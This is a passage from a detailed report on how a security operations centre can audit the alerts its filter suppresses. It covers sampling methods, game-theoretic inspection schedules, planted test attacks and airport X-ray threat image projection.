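Suppose reviewers recognise every attack and correctly clear 99% of harmless alerts (a specificity of 99%). In 28,500 reviews, they would flag about 285 harmless alerts and three attack alerts. If the manager treated all 288 as attacks, she would conclude that the filter was suppressing 96 attack alerts a day instead of one, and would put its miss rate at 91% instead of 10%.

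The usual remedy is for a more experienced analyst to investigate every flagged alert. At an hour each, the 288 alerts would add only 36 shifts to the 594 for the first reading. If the second analyst also cleared 99% of the harmless ones, about three false flags would remain alongside the three real misses. More might remain, because the second analyst may misjudge an alert for the same reason the first did. The last few therefore need a full investigation, perhaps including a call to the user.

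Second reading also affects how cautious the first readers can be. Telling them that a needless escalation does little harm should help them miss fewer attacks, but will probably lower their specificity. At 95% specificity, they would flag about 1,425 harmless alerts, and the second reading would take 178 shifts.

Reading the flags again does nothing about attack alerts that the first reader cleared. In the earlier illustration, a skilled reviewer of suppressed alerts missed 19% of the attack alerts among them. A clean sample then supports a weaker limit:

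upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ (*n* × share of attack alerts that reviewers recognise)

If analysts recognised 81% of the attacks they reviewed, the SOC would need about 35,200 clean reviews instead of 28,500. A second analyst could also reread some of the cleared alerts without seeing the first verdict. However, attacks would be even rarer among these alerts than in the original sample, so she would probably find none and learn little about how many the first analyst had missed.

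Barnett and Godjevac (2011), who worked for the records company Iron Mountain, compared seven groups of reviewers assessing the same documents for legal review. Agreement among the groups was low, and no pair clearly gave a better assessment than the rest, so a second opinion may not be a reliable check. If experienced analysts disagree about what counts as an attack alert, a larger sample won't resolve their disagreement. The SOC needs written criteria before the audit starts, including how to record a failed attempt and what to do when the evidence is inconclusive.

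### What small samples find

Small random samples are much better at finding common faults in a filter than at finding missed attacks, because a filter can wrongly suppress alerts that have nothing to do with an attack. For example, if a SOC retires a vulnerability scanner but leaves its allowlist entry in place, the entry will hide every alert about a laptop that takes over the scanner's address, whether or not anyone has attacked the laptop.

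If outdated or overly broad rules account for 5% of the suppressed alerts in the worked example, or 475 a day, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one of those alerts. Reviewing the sample takes ten hours. For a fault that affects 1% of suppressed alerts, the same chance requires a sample of 300. Both sample sizes come from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the share of affected alerts.

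To find such faults, the reviewer has to check both whether each alert came from an attack and whether the reason for suppressing it was sound. If she checks only for an attack, she might correctly record "no attack" for a harmless alert about the laptop and overlook the faulty rule.

Finding one wrongly suppressed alert can be enough to fix the problem. When an engineer removes the old allowlist entry, all later alerts about the laptop can reach the queue, including any that an intruder causes. An audit can therefore prevent missed attacks even if its sample contains no attack. But a small sample will probably miss a rule that hides only three alerts a month, even if one of them matters a great deal.

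Random samples also give the SOC an unbiased baseline, because the estimate doesn't depend on anyone's guess about the filter's weaknesses. Threat hunters search where they expect to find intruders, and customers report the attacks they notice, so neither can show how the filter performs overall. The sample also provides the estimate of missed attacks needed to correct for verification bias. Three attack alerts in 28,500 reviews would give 3 ÷ 28,500 × 9,500, or one missed attack alert a day, and so a miss rate of 10%.

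For common faults, the baseline becomes useful within months. If a SOC reviewed 600 suppressed alerts in January and found 12 unsound suppressions, then found 36 among 600 in June, the increase would be unlikely to be due to chance. The manager could look for a rule or model that had changed since January. The manager couldn't use the same samples to track missed attacks, because at 600 reviews a month the analysts would find only one missed attack about every 16 months.

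The reviews can also improve a learned filter by providing verdicts on the kinds of alert it normally keeps from analysts, as AACT's sampling does at Sophos. A SOC can find more attacks with the same number of reviews by sampling suspicious alerts more heavily, but it has to record each alert's chance of selection to keep the estimate unbiased.

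## Choosing which suppressed alerts to audit

A simple random sample gives every suppressed alert the same chance of review, although some are much more likely than others to come from an attack. If a SOC can tell roughly which ones, it can use stratified sampling to devote more of its reviews to them. It divides the alerts into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each.

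### Two groups and 100 reviews a day

Suppose the SOC in the worked example can audit 100 suppressed alerts a day, which takes about two shifts. The filter misses one attack alert a day on average. Suppose also that 500 of the 9,500 suppressed alerts look risky, and that 80% of the misses are among them.

A simple random sample of 100 would find a miss about every 95 days. If analysts instead review 80 alerts from the risky group and 20 from the rest, the average number of misses they find per day is:

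(80 ÷ 500) × 0.8 + (20 ÷ 9,000) × 0.2 ≈ 0.128

That is one about every 8 days, or twelve times as many for the same work.

The raw results now exaggerate how often the filter misses attacks, though. After a year, the analysts would have found about 47 misses in 36,500 reviews. If the manager applied that rate to all 9,500 suppressed alerts, she would conclude that the filter missed 12 attack alerts a day and that its miss rate was 58% instead of 10%.

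The Horvitz–Thompson estimator corrects for this by giving each miss a weight:

estimated misses = sum of (1 ÷ chance of selection) over all the misses found

An alert in the risky group has an 80 in 500 chance of selection, so each miss found there counts as 6.25 misses. An alert in the rest has a 20 in 9,000 chance, so each miss found there counts as 450. The estimate is unbiased because a miss that analysts select one time in 450 counts as 450 when they select it, so it adds one to the estimate on average.

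An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate in any particular year. The true total here is 365 misses. The 47 misses from the risky group contribute about 292 to the estimate, close to the true number for that group. But the analysts would find a miss among the other alerts only about once in six years. In most years they would find none, and the estimate would be 292 misses, a miss rate of about 8%. In a year when they found one, the estimate would jump to 742, a miss rate of 18%.

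### Dividing the reviews

To get the most accurate estimate from a fixed number of reviews, a SOC can use Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman:

reviews in a group ∝ number of alerts in the group × standard deviation within the group

Because missed attacks are rare, each group's standard deviation is almost exactly the square root of its elusion rate. Multiplying it by the group's size gives 500 × √0.0016 = 20 for the risky group and 9,000 × √0.0000222 ≈ 42 for the rest. The best split of 100 reviews is therefore about 32 for the risky group and 68 for the group that looks safe.

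In the table below, the last column is the standard deviation of the year's estimate, when the true total is 365.

| Method | Reviews in risky group | Reviews in rest | Days per miss found | Typical error in year's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 5 | about 95 | 95 | 185 |
| Neyman allocation | 32 | 68 | 19 | 118 |
| Even split | 50 | 50 | 12 | 125 |
| Heavy targeting | 80 | 20 | 8 | 185 |
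| Risky group only | 100 | 0 | 6 | no estimate for the rest |

The 80/20 split finds far more misses than a simple random sample but estimates the total no better, because its very good estimate for the risky group happens to be offset by a very poor one for the rest. Neyman allocation gives an estimate as good as a simple random sample of about 244 reviews a day would. The even split is nearly as accurate as Neyman allocation and finds misses more often, so it is probably the better choice for a SOC that wants both.

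Neyman's formula requires the elusion rate of each group, which is what the audit is meant to measure, so the SOC has to start with a guess and revise it. A bad guess makes the estimate less accurate but doesn't bias it, as long as the weights match the chances of selection the SOC actually used. If the 500 "risky" alerts were no riskier than the others, the SOC would still find a miss every 95 days with the 80/20 split, but the typical error would rise from 185 to 394.

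The SOC would also find it hard to confirm that the risky group contains 80% of the misses. With 20 reviews a day, it would check 7,300 alerts from the rest in a year. If all were harmless, the 3 ÷ *n* limit would still allow 3.7 misses a day among the 9,000, so the SOC couldn't show that the risky group contained even a fifth of all misses. Reviewing 50 a day from the rest would lower the limit to about 1.5 misses a day.

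If the SOC reviews only the risky group, it finds the most misses but learns nothing about the other 9,000 alerts. They have no chance of being selected, so weighting the sample cannot account for them. The SOC would report 0.8 misses a day whether those alerts contained one miss a week or twenty a day.

Reviewers shouldn't know which group an alert came from, because they may read alerts from the "safe" pile less carefully. Mixing the two samples also means that reviewers see attacks more often. Under the 80/20 split, about one alert in 780 is an attack alert, compared with one in 9,500 in a simple random sample.

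### What can mark an alert as risky

The easiest signal to use is a score near the cut-off, because a small scoring error could put such an alert on the wrong side. But like a bank's below-the-line test, this signal misses alerts that the filter scored very low or that an allowlist removed before scoring. The score also has to be near the SOC's real cut-off. Chowdhury and Tanvir's uncertainty bands centre on one-half, so they can't help anyone choose among suppressed alerts.

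A second model can also score the suppressed alerts, and the SOC can audit the ones that this model would not have suppressed. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, the five ways of organising an agent often missed different alerts, which suggests that disagreement is informative. AIDA has a separate challenger for a similar purpose, but the challenger examines only one investigation at a time.

This method cannot find errors that both models share. Suppose a filter suppresses 30 attack alerts a month and the second model would also have suppressed 20 of them, perhaps because both models learned from the same analysts' closures. Auditing every disagreement can then find at most 10. If engineers retrain the filter on those 10, the models will disagree less often, and the SOC may take this as a sign of improvement while the filter continues to suppress the other 20.

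A second model is more useful if it relies on different evidence. Two classifiers trained on the same alert history will probably share many errors even if their algorithms differ. Intezer's memory scans contradicted many "mitigated" labels because the scans examined evidence that the original product had not.

Rare combinations of alerts on one machine are another signal. Each alert may look harmless by itself, as in van Ede's phishing example, even if the SOC has almost never seen them together. The number of alerts can also be unusual, as it was for the captured database server at the supercomputing centre. But neither signal would have revealed the bitcoin miner there, which raised a single alert. Looking for rare combinations also fails when an intruder spreads activity over several machines or many weeks, or when merging alerts has removed the details that made the combination unusual.

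Some SOCs would start with alerts about their most valuable assets, such as payroll servers, because missing an attack on one would do more harm, though an alert about one isn't necessarily more likely to come from an attack. This approach neglects the ordinary laptops where an intruder may first get in, and any machine the SOC doesn't know it has.

New and broad suppression rules also deserve attention, because a new rule has no track record and a broad one may hide kinds of alert that its writer never considered. A small random sample of the alerts a new rule hides will usually reveal a common fault. But old, narrow rules can also be wrong, like the allowlist entry for the retired scanner, and checking rules doesn't reveal a learned filter's mistakes.

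A SOC can combine these signals, for instance by putting any alert with at least two of them in the risky group. Using more signals covers more kinds of miss but also enlarges the group, and a "risky" group of 5,000 alerts would be of little use. A quiet attack on an ordinary machine that both models score as harmless will still fall outside the risky group, so only reviews of the other alerts could find it.

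### Sampling that learns as it goes

In the two-group example, the SOC fixes its groups and sample sizes in advance, but adaptive methods adjust the sampling after each review. *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2017) describes an adaptive method for software that decides whether two database records refer to the same thing, such as one product in two shops' catalogues. True matches are very rare among all possible pairs, and people have to check pairs by hand to measure how many matches the software missed.

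The software gives each pair a similarity score. OASIS uses the scores as follows:

1. It sorts the pairs into groups by score. Between 30 and 60 groups worked well for most of the data sets.
2. It takes the average score in each group as a first guess at the group's match rate.
3. It calculates how often to sample each group so that the final estimate varies as little as possible, and mixes in a small share of plain random sampling.
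4. It draws a group at random using these probabilities, then a random pair from that group, and a person decides whether the pair matches.
5. It gives the answer a weight, which is the group's share of all pairs divided by the group's chance of selection in step 4.
6. It updates the group's match rate and the overall estimate, then returns to step 3.

Sampling more often where it matters and correcting with weights is called importance sampling. In a SOC, suppressed alerts would correspond to the pairs that the software rejected, and missed attacks to missed matches. If the aim is to estimate the miss rate, the formula in step 3 makes the number of rejected pairs sampled from each group proportional to the group's size times the square root of its match rate. This is Neyman allocation for rare events, with the guessed match rates updated after every answer.

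On data with more than 3,000 non-matches for every match, OASIS needed up to 83% fewer labels than existing methods for an equally accurate estimate. A reduction that large would cut 10,000 reviews to 1,700. Marchant and Rubinstein also found that stratified sampling did little better than simple random sampling when reviews were divided in proportion to group size. The same is true in the two-group example, where a proportional split is 5 and 95. Dividing alerts into groups saves little work unless the SOC samples some groups at a higher rate than others.

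The 83% comes from matching records, not security alerts, and several conditions would be worse in a SOC. The labels in the tests came from data sets with known matches, whereas analysts make mistakes. The set of record pairs also stayed the same, while a SOC suppresses new alerts every day. In one run, on about 54,000 pairs with 50 matches, the estimated match rates took about 4,000 labels to settle and the sampling probabilities took about 8,500. At 100 reviews a day, that would be 40 and 85 days. Attack alerts in the worked example are about one-ninth as common as matches were in that run, so the SOC would probably need longer, and its filter might change in the meantime.

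The share of plain random sampling in step 3 gives every group a chance of selection. Marchant and Rubinstein prove that this makes the estimate converge on the true value, and in their experiments they set the share at 0.1%. At that level, a SOC that reviews 100 alerts a day would make one purely random selection every ten days. If the scores were badly wrong about one group, the SOC could take years to find out, and a single miss found there could count up to 1,000 times as much as in a simple random sample. With a share of 20%, no miss could count more than five times as much. The SOC would give up some efficiency in return for an estimate that depends less on good scores.

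Active testing, a related method from machine learning, selects alerts individually. A separate model predicts how likely the filter is to be wrong about each unreviewed suppressed alert. The software then draws one alert at random, favouring those the model rates as more likely errors. After an analyst reviews it, the software weights the result to correct for the unequal chances of selection and updates the model before the next draw. This can target reviews more precisely than grouping alerts can. But if the model makes the same errors as the filter, missed attacks get a low chance of selection and large weights, and the estimate becomes as unstable as the one from the 80/20 split.

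### When attackers know what the SOC checks

Attackers who learn which alerts a SOC tends to ignore can choose techniques that raise only those alerts, and the methods above don't account for this. For example, a SOC that inspects alerts only from its most valuable machines may never notice an intruder who stays on the others. *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings* (Schlenker, Xu and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to argue for inspecting alerts at random, with probabilities that allow for the attacker's response.

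Suppose a SOC can audit 90 suppressed alerts a day. There are 90 about payroll servers and 90 about staff laptops. An undetected attack on a payroll server costs $300,000, and one on a laptop costs $150,000. Each attack raises one alert, and inspecting that alert stops the attack. The attacker knows how many alerts of each type the SOC inspects, but not which ones, and picks the target with the higher expected damage:

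expected damage = cost of an undetected attack × (1 − share of that type inspected)

| Payroll alerts inspected | Laptop alerts inspected | Expected damage, payroll attack | Expected damage, laptop attack | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | $0 | $150,000 | Laptop |
| 45 | 45 | $150,000 | $75,000 | Payroll server |
| 60 | 30 | $100,000 | $100,000 | Either |

If the SOC inspects only alerts from the payroll servers, the attacker targets the laptops and the expected damage is $150,000. An even split leads to the same expected damage, because the payroll servers are then the better target. With 60 inspections for the payroll servers and 30 for the laptops, the expected damage is $100,000 whichever target the attacker picks. This is the best the SOC can do, because moving one inspection from either type to the other would make one of the targets more attractive. The SOC must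 choose the 60 at random from the 90 payroll server alerts. If analysts always opened the first 60 of the day, the attacker could avoid inspection by waiting until the evening.

The 60/30 split is the best choice if the attacker knows the policy. If the attacker instead picks a target by tossing a coin, inspecting all the payroll alerts would cost only $75,000 on average, compared with $100,000 for the 60/30 split. Random inspection protects against attackers who adapt, but it costs more if they don't.

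### Larger games

Schlenker and colleagues consulted US Air Force experts when developing their model. It covers many systems and alert types, and analysts who differ in speed and skill. Each attack method raises each type of alert with a given probability. The best policy in this model is hard to calculate, partly because analysts can't split an alert. If each alert takes 40% of an analyst's shift, she can finish only two per shift, so no mixture of schedules will give her an average of 2.5.

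They compared their method with two simpler ones in randomly generated games with 20 systems and 10 analysts. Each undetected attack meant a loss of between 1 and 10 points. With four alert types, the average loss was 7.52 points with their method, 17% less than the 9.09 points from always taking the highest-priority alerts from the most critical systems. Random allocation led to an average loss of 9.65 points. The organisations in these games were invented, and the attacker behaved as the model assumes.

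In *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization* by Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2017), the defender chooses a random order of alert types and works through them until the budget runs out. The paper applies this method to snooping on medical records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The hospital's software raised 863,989 alerts in five weekdays, for instance when an employee opened the record of a co-worker, a near neighbour or someone with the same surname. The random order matters because a snooper who knows that the hospital always checks surname alerts first can choose a victim with a different surname.

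Exact solutions are slow to compute, so Laszka and colleagues tested a faster approximation on three departments and 12 patients and found it came very close to the best possible policy. They didn't compare that policy with the hospital's usual practice, so the study doesn't show how many more snoopers it would catch. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) extends this kind of game to several attackers, who may decide not to attack if the risk of detection is too high.

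*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) extends the game over many periods, so that the attacker can respond to past inspections and the defender to the day's alerts. The software starts with one simple policy for each side. In each round, it calculates each side's best mixture of the policies it has so far, trains a new policy for each side to beat the other's mixture, and adds both new policies to the mix of options. This usually took fewer than 10 rounds. *SAC-AP* (2022) uses a similar game with a different learning algorithm.

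Tong and colleagues tested the method on recorded network traffic, with alerts from Suricata, an open-source intrusion detector. They multiplied the real number of false alerts by 100 to imitate a larger network, which gave about 92,000 per half-hour. In the main comparison, the defender could inspect 1,000 alerts. Measured by expected loss, the learned policy was 50% better than dividing the inspections evenly among alert types, which was much better than following Suricata's own priority grades.

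The priority grades did badly because the two top-priority alert types alone produced about 48,000 false alerts per half-hour, so a defender who worked down the list would never finish them. Four of the seven attacks in the test also raised no top-priority alerts. Any SOC could check its own data for these problems.

Inspecting about 1% of the alerts could still catch an attack because each attack raised several alerts. One attack raised just six, all of a type with about 1,600 false alerts per half-hour. If the defender used 500 of the 1,000 inspections on that type, the chance of inspecting at least one of the six would be about 89%. Types with few false alerts can be monitored with few inspections, but a fixed priority order doesn't take this into account.

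Tong and colleagues' method did only 5% worse when the defender misjudged the attacker's resources. In a second test, on credit card fraud, assuming a clever attacker was a disadvantage when the attacker simply chose the most damaging frauds, and the method from *Get Your Workload in Order* did 8% to 13% better. But with a larger inspection budget, an attacker who planned more carefully could make the *Get Your Workload in Order* method nearly 18% worse.

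### Do these games apply to an audit?

All these models assume that the defender knows which attacks are possible, which alerts each one raises and how much damage it does, so they leave out new kinds of attack. Tong and colleagues left out one attack from their data because it raised no alerts. Tong's and Laszka's teams also treat an attack as detected if the defender inspects any of its alerts, but real analysts sometimes close such alerts as harmless. Schlenker and colleagues do allow for analysts who fail to recognise an attack.

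Timing is a larger problem. In the games, an inspection stops the attack, but an analyst who audits yesterday's suppressed alerts may find the intruder only after the payroll files have been stolen. The models therefore describe choosing alerts for the queue better than they describe auditing suppressed ones.

Attackers could exploit targeted auditing by learning which signals define the risky group of 500 alerts and avoiding them all. Every missed attack would then be among the other 9,000 alerts, and the 80/20 split would find one every 450 days, compared with every 95 days for a simple random sample. If every miss did equal harm and the attacker knew the policy exactly, the best defence would be simple random sampling, which gives all 9,500 alerts the same chance of being audited.

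Neither policy does much to deter an attack that raises a single alert, which has about a 99% or higher chance of escaping the audit. The policies differ more for attacks that raise more alerts. If an intruder causes 100 suppressed alerts outside the risky group in one day, a simple random sample of 100 has a 65% chance of including at least one of them. The chance is 43% with the even split and 20% with the 80/20 split.

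An attacker can probably learn less about a SOC's audit than about its filter. Many customers may use the same filter, and an intruder can test some of its reactions from outside, but only the SOC's own staff need to know which suppressed alerts it reviews. Laszka and colleagues still assume that the attacker can work out the policy, following the cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A former employee might know the signals. The SOC can change the signals from time to time and have software select alerts at random. If it also does about half of its reviews outside the risky group, an attacker who knows every signal still can't rule out an audit.

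## Planted tests, later checks and the records they need

Even in a well-targeted audit, reviewers spend nearly all their time on harmless alerts. A SOC can avoid this with a planted test, in which someone runs known attack activity on the network, or inserts labelled attack alerts ahead of the filter, and counts how many reach an analyst.

If the SOC in the worked example plants 100 attack alerts and the filter suppresses 10, the estimated miss rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 18%. The software records which alerts were planted, so nobody has to search for the suppressed ones. Analysts need 15 hours, or nearly two shifts, to triage the 90 that get through. With random sampling, the manager needed 594 shifts to conclude that the miss rate was probably below 22%.

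If the filter passes every planted alert, the 3 ÷ *n* rule applies directly to the miss rate. To show that the rate is below 2%, the SOC needs 150 planted alerts with no misses, compared with 142,500 clean reviews of suppressed alerts.

These figures assume that the planted alerts are independent tests. If the 100 alerts are ten attacks copied ten times each, and the filter treats all copies alike, the SOC has in effect run only ten tests. One failure in ten is consistent with miss rates from under 1% to about 45%.

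The result also holds only for attacks like those planted. Suppose half the planted alerts come from noisy scans and half from quiet logins with stolen passwords. If the filter passes all the scan alerts but suppresses 20% of the login alerts, its overall miss rate in the test is 10%. But if nine in ten real attack alerts come from quiet logins, its true miss rate is 18%. A SOC should therefore report a result for each kind of attack as well as the total.

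Tests at the US Department of the Interior show how much the choice of attack can matter. The department's watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), simulated attacks on the department's public-facing systems. It reported in a memorandum that the department had detected the attacks and responded as agreed in advance, according to Nextgov's *Interior’s Cyber Threat Detection and Defenses are Sufficient, OIG Finds* (2022).

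The watchdog then tried to steal data from one of the department's cloud systems. It ran more than 100 tests in a week and took over a gigabyte of invented personal records, according to the Interior Department OIG's *The U.S. Department of the Interior Needs To Better Protect Data* (2024). The department's data-protection software blocked none of the tests, and its analysts recognised none as malicious. The inspectors blamed a lack of measures to prevent or detect well-known techniques, so the main problem was probably that alerts were never raised, rather than that they were suppressed.

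### Finding out which stage failed

Inserting test alerts tests the filter and the analysts. Running a real attack technique also tests the logging and the detection rules, but when an attack goes undetected, the SOC has to work out which of these stages missed it.

| Outcome of the planted attack | What failed | Effect on the filter's miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| No log entry | Logging | Left out |
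| Log entry but no alert | Detection rule | Left out |
| Alert suppressed | Filter | Counts as a miss |
| Alert closed by an analyst | Analyst | Counts as passed |
| Alert escalated | Nothing | Counts as passed |

When attacks raise several alerts each, the SOC needs to count the attacks left with no alerts as well as the individual alerts wrongly suppressed. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a simulation study, distinguishes an attack alert that a model closes from a detected attack left with no alert at all. The attack disappears from the analysts' queue only in the second case. If a filter had suppressed 1,000 of the 1,101 alerts from the database intrusion at the supercomputing centre, its miss rate for those alerts would have been 91%, but analysts could still have found the attack from the other 101.

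The size of the queue matters too, so a planted alert should count as having reached an analyst only if it ranks high enough for someone to open it that day. In the same simulation, a set of signature rules found 73% of the attacks while raising 4,640 false positives a day, but only 1% when limited to 100 false positives. A method that combined alerts and gave more weight to rare ones found 49% when limited to ten. The simulation favours methods that combine alerts, so the 49% is a best case.

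### What attack simulations have measured

The largest recent results come from companies that sell attack simulation. *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) describes Picus Security's analysis of more than 338 million simulated attacks on its customers between January and June 2026. The customers' systems logged 58% of the attacks, but only 14% led to a meaningful alert. A year earlier, Picus Security (2025) had reported 54% and 14%, so the extra logging hadn't increased the share of attacks that led to an alert.

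Most of the other 86% of attacks apparently raised no alert, so the 14% figure doesn't imply that filters suppressed them. Picus's figures also don't cover what happened after an alert was raised, so they can't show what share of alerts reached an analyst. A sample of 338 million must contain many repeats, and its size is little evidence of how well the attacks represent real ones. The mix of attacks clearly affects the results, since according to Underhill, customers' defences blocked about 90% of attempts to spread to other machines by starting a service, but only about 10% of attempts to explore a system and collect data.

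In such reports, an attack can count as "detected" even if it was only recorded in a log that nobody read. The *State of the Breach Report* (2026) from SafeBreach, another simulation company, counts an action as detected if a security product logged it, raised an alert about it or otherwise noticed it. For Picus's customers, using that definition could raise the detection rate from 14% to 58%.

The low alert rate also means that a SOC has to run many attacks to measure a filter. If 14% of planted attacks raise an alert, 100 attacks provide only about 14 tests of the filter. If the filter suppressed one of those 14 alerts, the confidence interval for its suppression rate would run from below 1% to 34%. To get 100 alerts, the SOC would have to run about 700 attacks. It can instead insert alerts directly and run a smaller number of full attacks to check the stages before the filter.

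### SAIBERSOC

*SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool for running such tests without the analysts knowing which attack is coming or when. The tool keeps a library of recorded network traffic from the stages of an attack, such as scanning for a target and breaking in. It joins several recordings, changes the addresses to match the SOC's network and feeds the result to the SOC's sensors. It then compares the analysts' reports with the attack's known addresses and methods.

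The researchers tried the method on 124 students, who worked mostly in pairs at a university SOC with recorded background traffic. One group used the default detection rules, and the other used the same rules minus 2,753 that reported activity the university allowed, such as chat programs. Both groups received the same two attacks, one that raised several high-priority alerts and one that raised a single alert.

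With the default rules, 57% of pairs reported at least one attack, compared with 71% with the reduced set. That difference could be due to chance. But the odds of reporting the attack with only one alert were about three times as high with the reduced set, a statistically significant difference. The attack alerts were identical in both conditions, so removing irrelevant alerts seems to have helped the students notice that attack's single alert.

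The students weren't professional analysts, and they knew that at least one attack would occur during the 50-minute session, so their detection rates can't be used to predict those of a working SOC. The experiment does support using planted attacks to compare two configurations, which requires less realism than estimating a true miss rate.

### Making the tests fair

An engineer who plants attacks has to make sure that the SOC's settings don't treat them differently from real ones. If the testing tool's address is on an allowlist, the filter will suppress attacks that it would pass from any other address. A detection rule that recognises the tool by name may cause the filter to pass attacks that it would suppress if a criminal ran them another way.

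*SIR-Bench* (2026) tests automated investigators with simulated cloud attacks based on 129 patterns from anonymised records of past incidents. A SOC could use its own incidents in the same way to create realistic tests. Its records only include incidents that somebody discovered, so it should also add techniques it has never caught.

Someone outside the triage team also has to know about each test, so that nobody shuts down a payroll server in response to an invented attack. The software should keep planted alerts out of the data used to train the filter. Otherwise the filter may learn to pass the test attacks while still suppressing real ones.

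### False threats in airport X-rays

Airports have used planted tests for years. Threat image projection (TIP) inserts stored X-ray pictures of bombs, guns and knives into the images of passengers' bags. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a planted image. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without it. TIP records which planted images screeners catch and which they miss. It also makes threats appear more often, to counter the tendency to overlook rare things.

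Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system had inserted these into the images of 2.9% of bags. About 100 threat images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, on a scale where 0 means that the differences between screeners' scores are entirely due to chance and 1 means that none are. The researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 159 to 324 images per screener.

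They also compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with higher TIP scores did better in the covert tests, but they found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the inserted ones. The TIP score was therefore useful for comparing screeners but overstated how many real threats they would find.

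Some images may have been too easy to spot. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The hit rate in Buser and colleagues' data also rose over the four years, and the researchers couldn't tell whether screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images.

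Inserted threats can also reveal lapses in attention. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) let 22 screeners work for up to an hour instead of the usual 20 minutes. The screeners' hit rate fell over the session only when the workload was high. An earlier study that the paper cites found that the hit rate fell from 94% to 87% after half an hour at more than 5.4 images a minute. A SOC could plant alerts at different times in a shift to see whether its analysts' hit rate also falls, but it would need about 270 planted alerts early in the shift and 270 late to have a good chance of detecting a drop of that size.

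More frequent threats may also keep people alert. In simulated video surveillance, participants missed about 45% of threats when two appeared in two hours, and 25% when threats were more frequent (Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats*).

### What a SOC can copy from airports

A SOC can copy the random insertion, automatic scoring and quick feedback. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, the SOC in the worked example would add about 15 planted alerts a day to its queue of 500. With ten shifts a day, an analyst would see about 1.5 per shift and need nearly four months to reach 100.

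But TIP tests only the screener, because nothing filters the images before she sees them. An alert planted in the queue likewise tests only the analyst. To test the filter, the SOC has to insert the alert before filtering starts.

Planted alerts are also harder to make realistic, because a screener judges one picture, whereas an analyst looks up the account, the computer and the surrounding activity. If the SOC inserts a false alert about the clerk's 03:10 login without adding a matching login to the logs, a careful analyst or agent will find no record of it and may rightly distrust the alert. The most convincing planted alert therefore comes from a real login to a test account, followed by real activity.

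Buser and colleagues warn that feedback can also mislead screeners, who may assume a bag is safe once the system has announced that it contains no false threat. Airports therefore still need covert tests with real objects, and a SOC still needs occasional full test attacks that nobody on the shift expects.

### Letting a few suppressed alerts through

Randomised pass-through uses the SOC's real alerts, so it can reveal attack techniques that planted tests miss because nobody thought to plant them. Software randomly selects a small share of the alerts that the filter has decided to suppress and sends them to the normal queue unmarked. AACT, the filter at Sophos described earlier, uses such a sample to measure its errors.

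If the SOC in the worked example sent 1% of its suppressed alerts to analysts, the queue would grow by 95 alerts a day, and reviewing them would take about two extra shifts. Because the filter misses one attack alert a day, analysts would find a missed attack alert in this sample about every 100 days. Each one they found would count as 100 misses in the estimate.

This is statistically the same as auditing a simple random sample of 95. The advantage is in how people read the alerts. In a separate audit pile, one alert in 9,500 comes from an attack, and the reviewer knows that the filter has already rejected all of them. In the mixed queue, about 1.5% of alerts come from attacks, and the analyst can't tell which ones the filter rejected. She may also see an alert from an attack while there is still time to stop the intruder.

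The software has to disguise the sampled alerts well, because an analyst who notices that every alert graded "informational" is part of the sample will start to treat those alerts differently. It also has to sample at each point where alerts are removed or merged. A sample drawn after the allowlist is applied can't include anything the allowlist removed, and one drawn after merging contains summaries instead of the separate alerts.

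Analysts judge these alerts the same way as any others, bad habits included, but a separate audit can allow more time for each alert. A SOC could combine the methods by sending a few of the closed pass-through alerts to a second reviewer.

### Learning from attacks discovered later

A SOC sometimes learns of a missed attack weeks later, when a customer complains or a bank reports stolen card numbers. Investigators can then list the accounts, machines, addresses and files involved and search the suppressed alerts for all of them. They should record whether software suppressed an alert, an analyst closed it, or no alert existed, because each case needs a different fix.

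The search has to start well before the first known damage. In the database intrusion at the supercomputing centre, Yang and colleagues found that the attacker had tried to connect to other servers the day before. In a random sample of 596 alerts, *SherAgent* (2026) found that most attacks ended within four hours but a few lasted up to a month.

Tracing known incidents can prove that a particular rule hid an attack, which a random sample will seldom do. But it underestimates the miss rate, because an attack is less likely to be discovered if all its alerts were suppressed. If a SOC traces 20 known incidents and finds that the filter hid the alerts for two, the 10% miss rate applies only to known incidents.

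A second check compares old alerts with new threat intelligence, which is information about attackers' addresses, files and methods. In the 3CX case, security products flagged the infected app a week before researchers published their findings. A company that had dismissed those warnings could have searched for them on the day of publication. File fingerprints suit this kind of search better than addresses do, because an attacker's address may have belonged to someone harmless a month earlier. A search for an address should therefore cover only the period when the attacker used it.

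The SOC can also rerun old alerts through a new version of its filter and investigate any that the old version suppressed and the new one passes. This is another way of using a second model to choose alerts for audit.

Threat hunters start from a suspicion instead. *When an AI SOC Gets It Wrong*, a post by the vendor Secure.com, gives the example of looking for intruders who move between machines in ways the detection rules don't catch. It also suggests reviewing low-severity alerts that software closed and checking for rules that haven't fired in an unusually long time. When hunters find an attack, investigators should check whether it triggered any suppressed alerts, so that the SOC can tell a filter error from a missing detection rule.

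### Estimating the attacks that nobody found

A SOC that has two separate ways of finding attacks can estimate how many attacks both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

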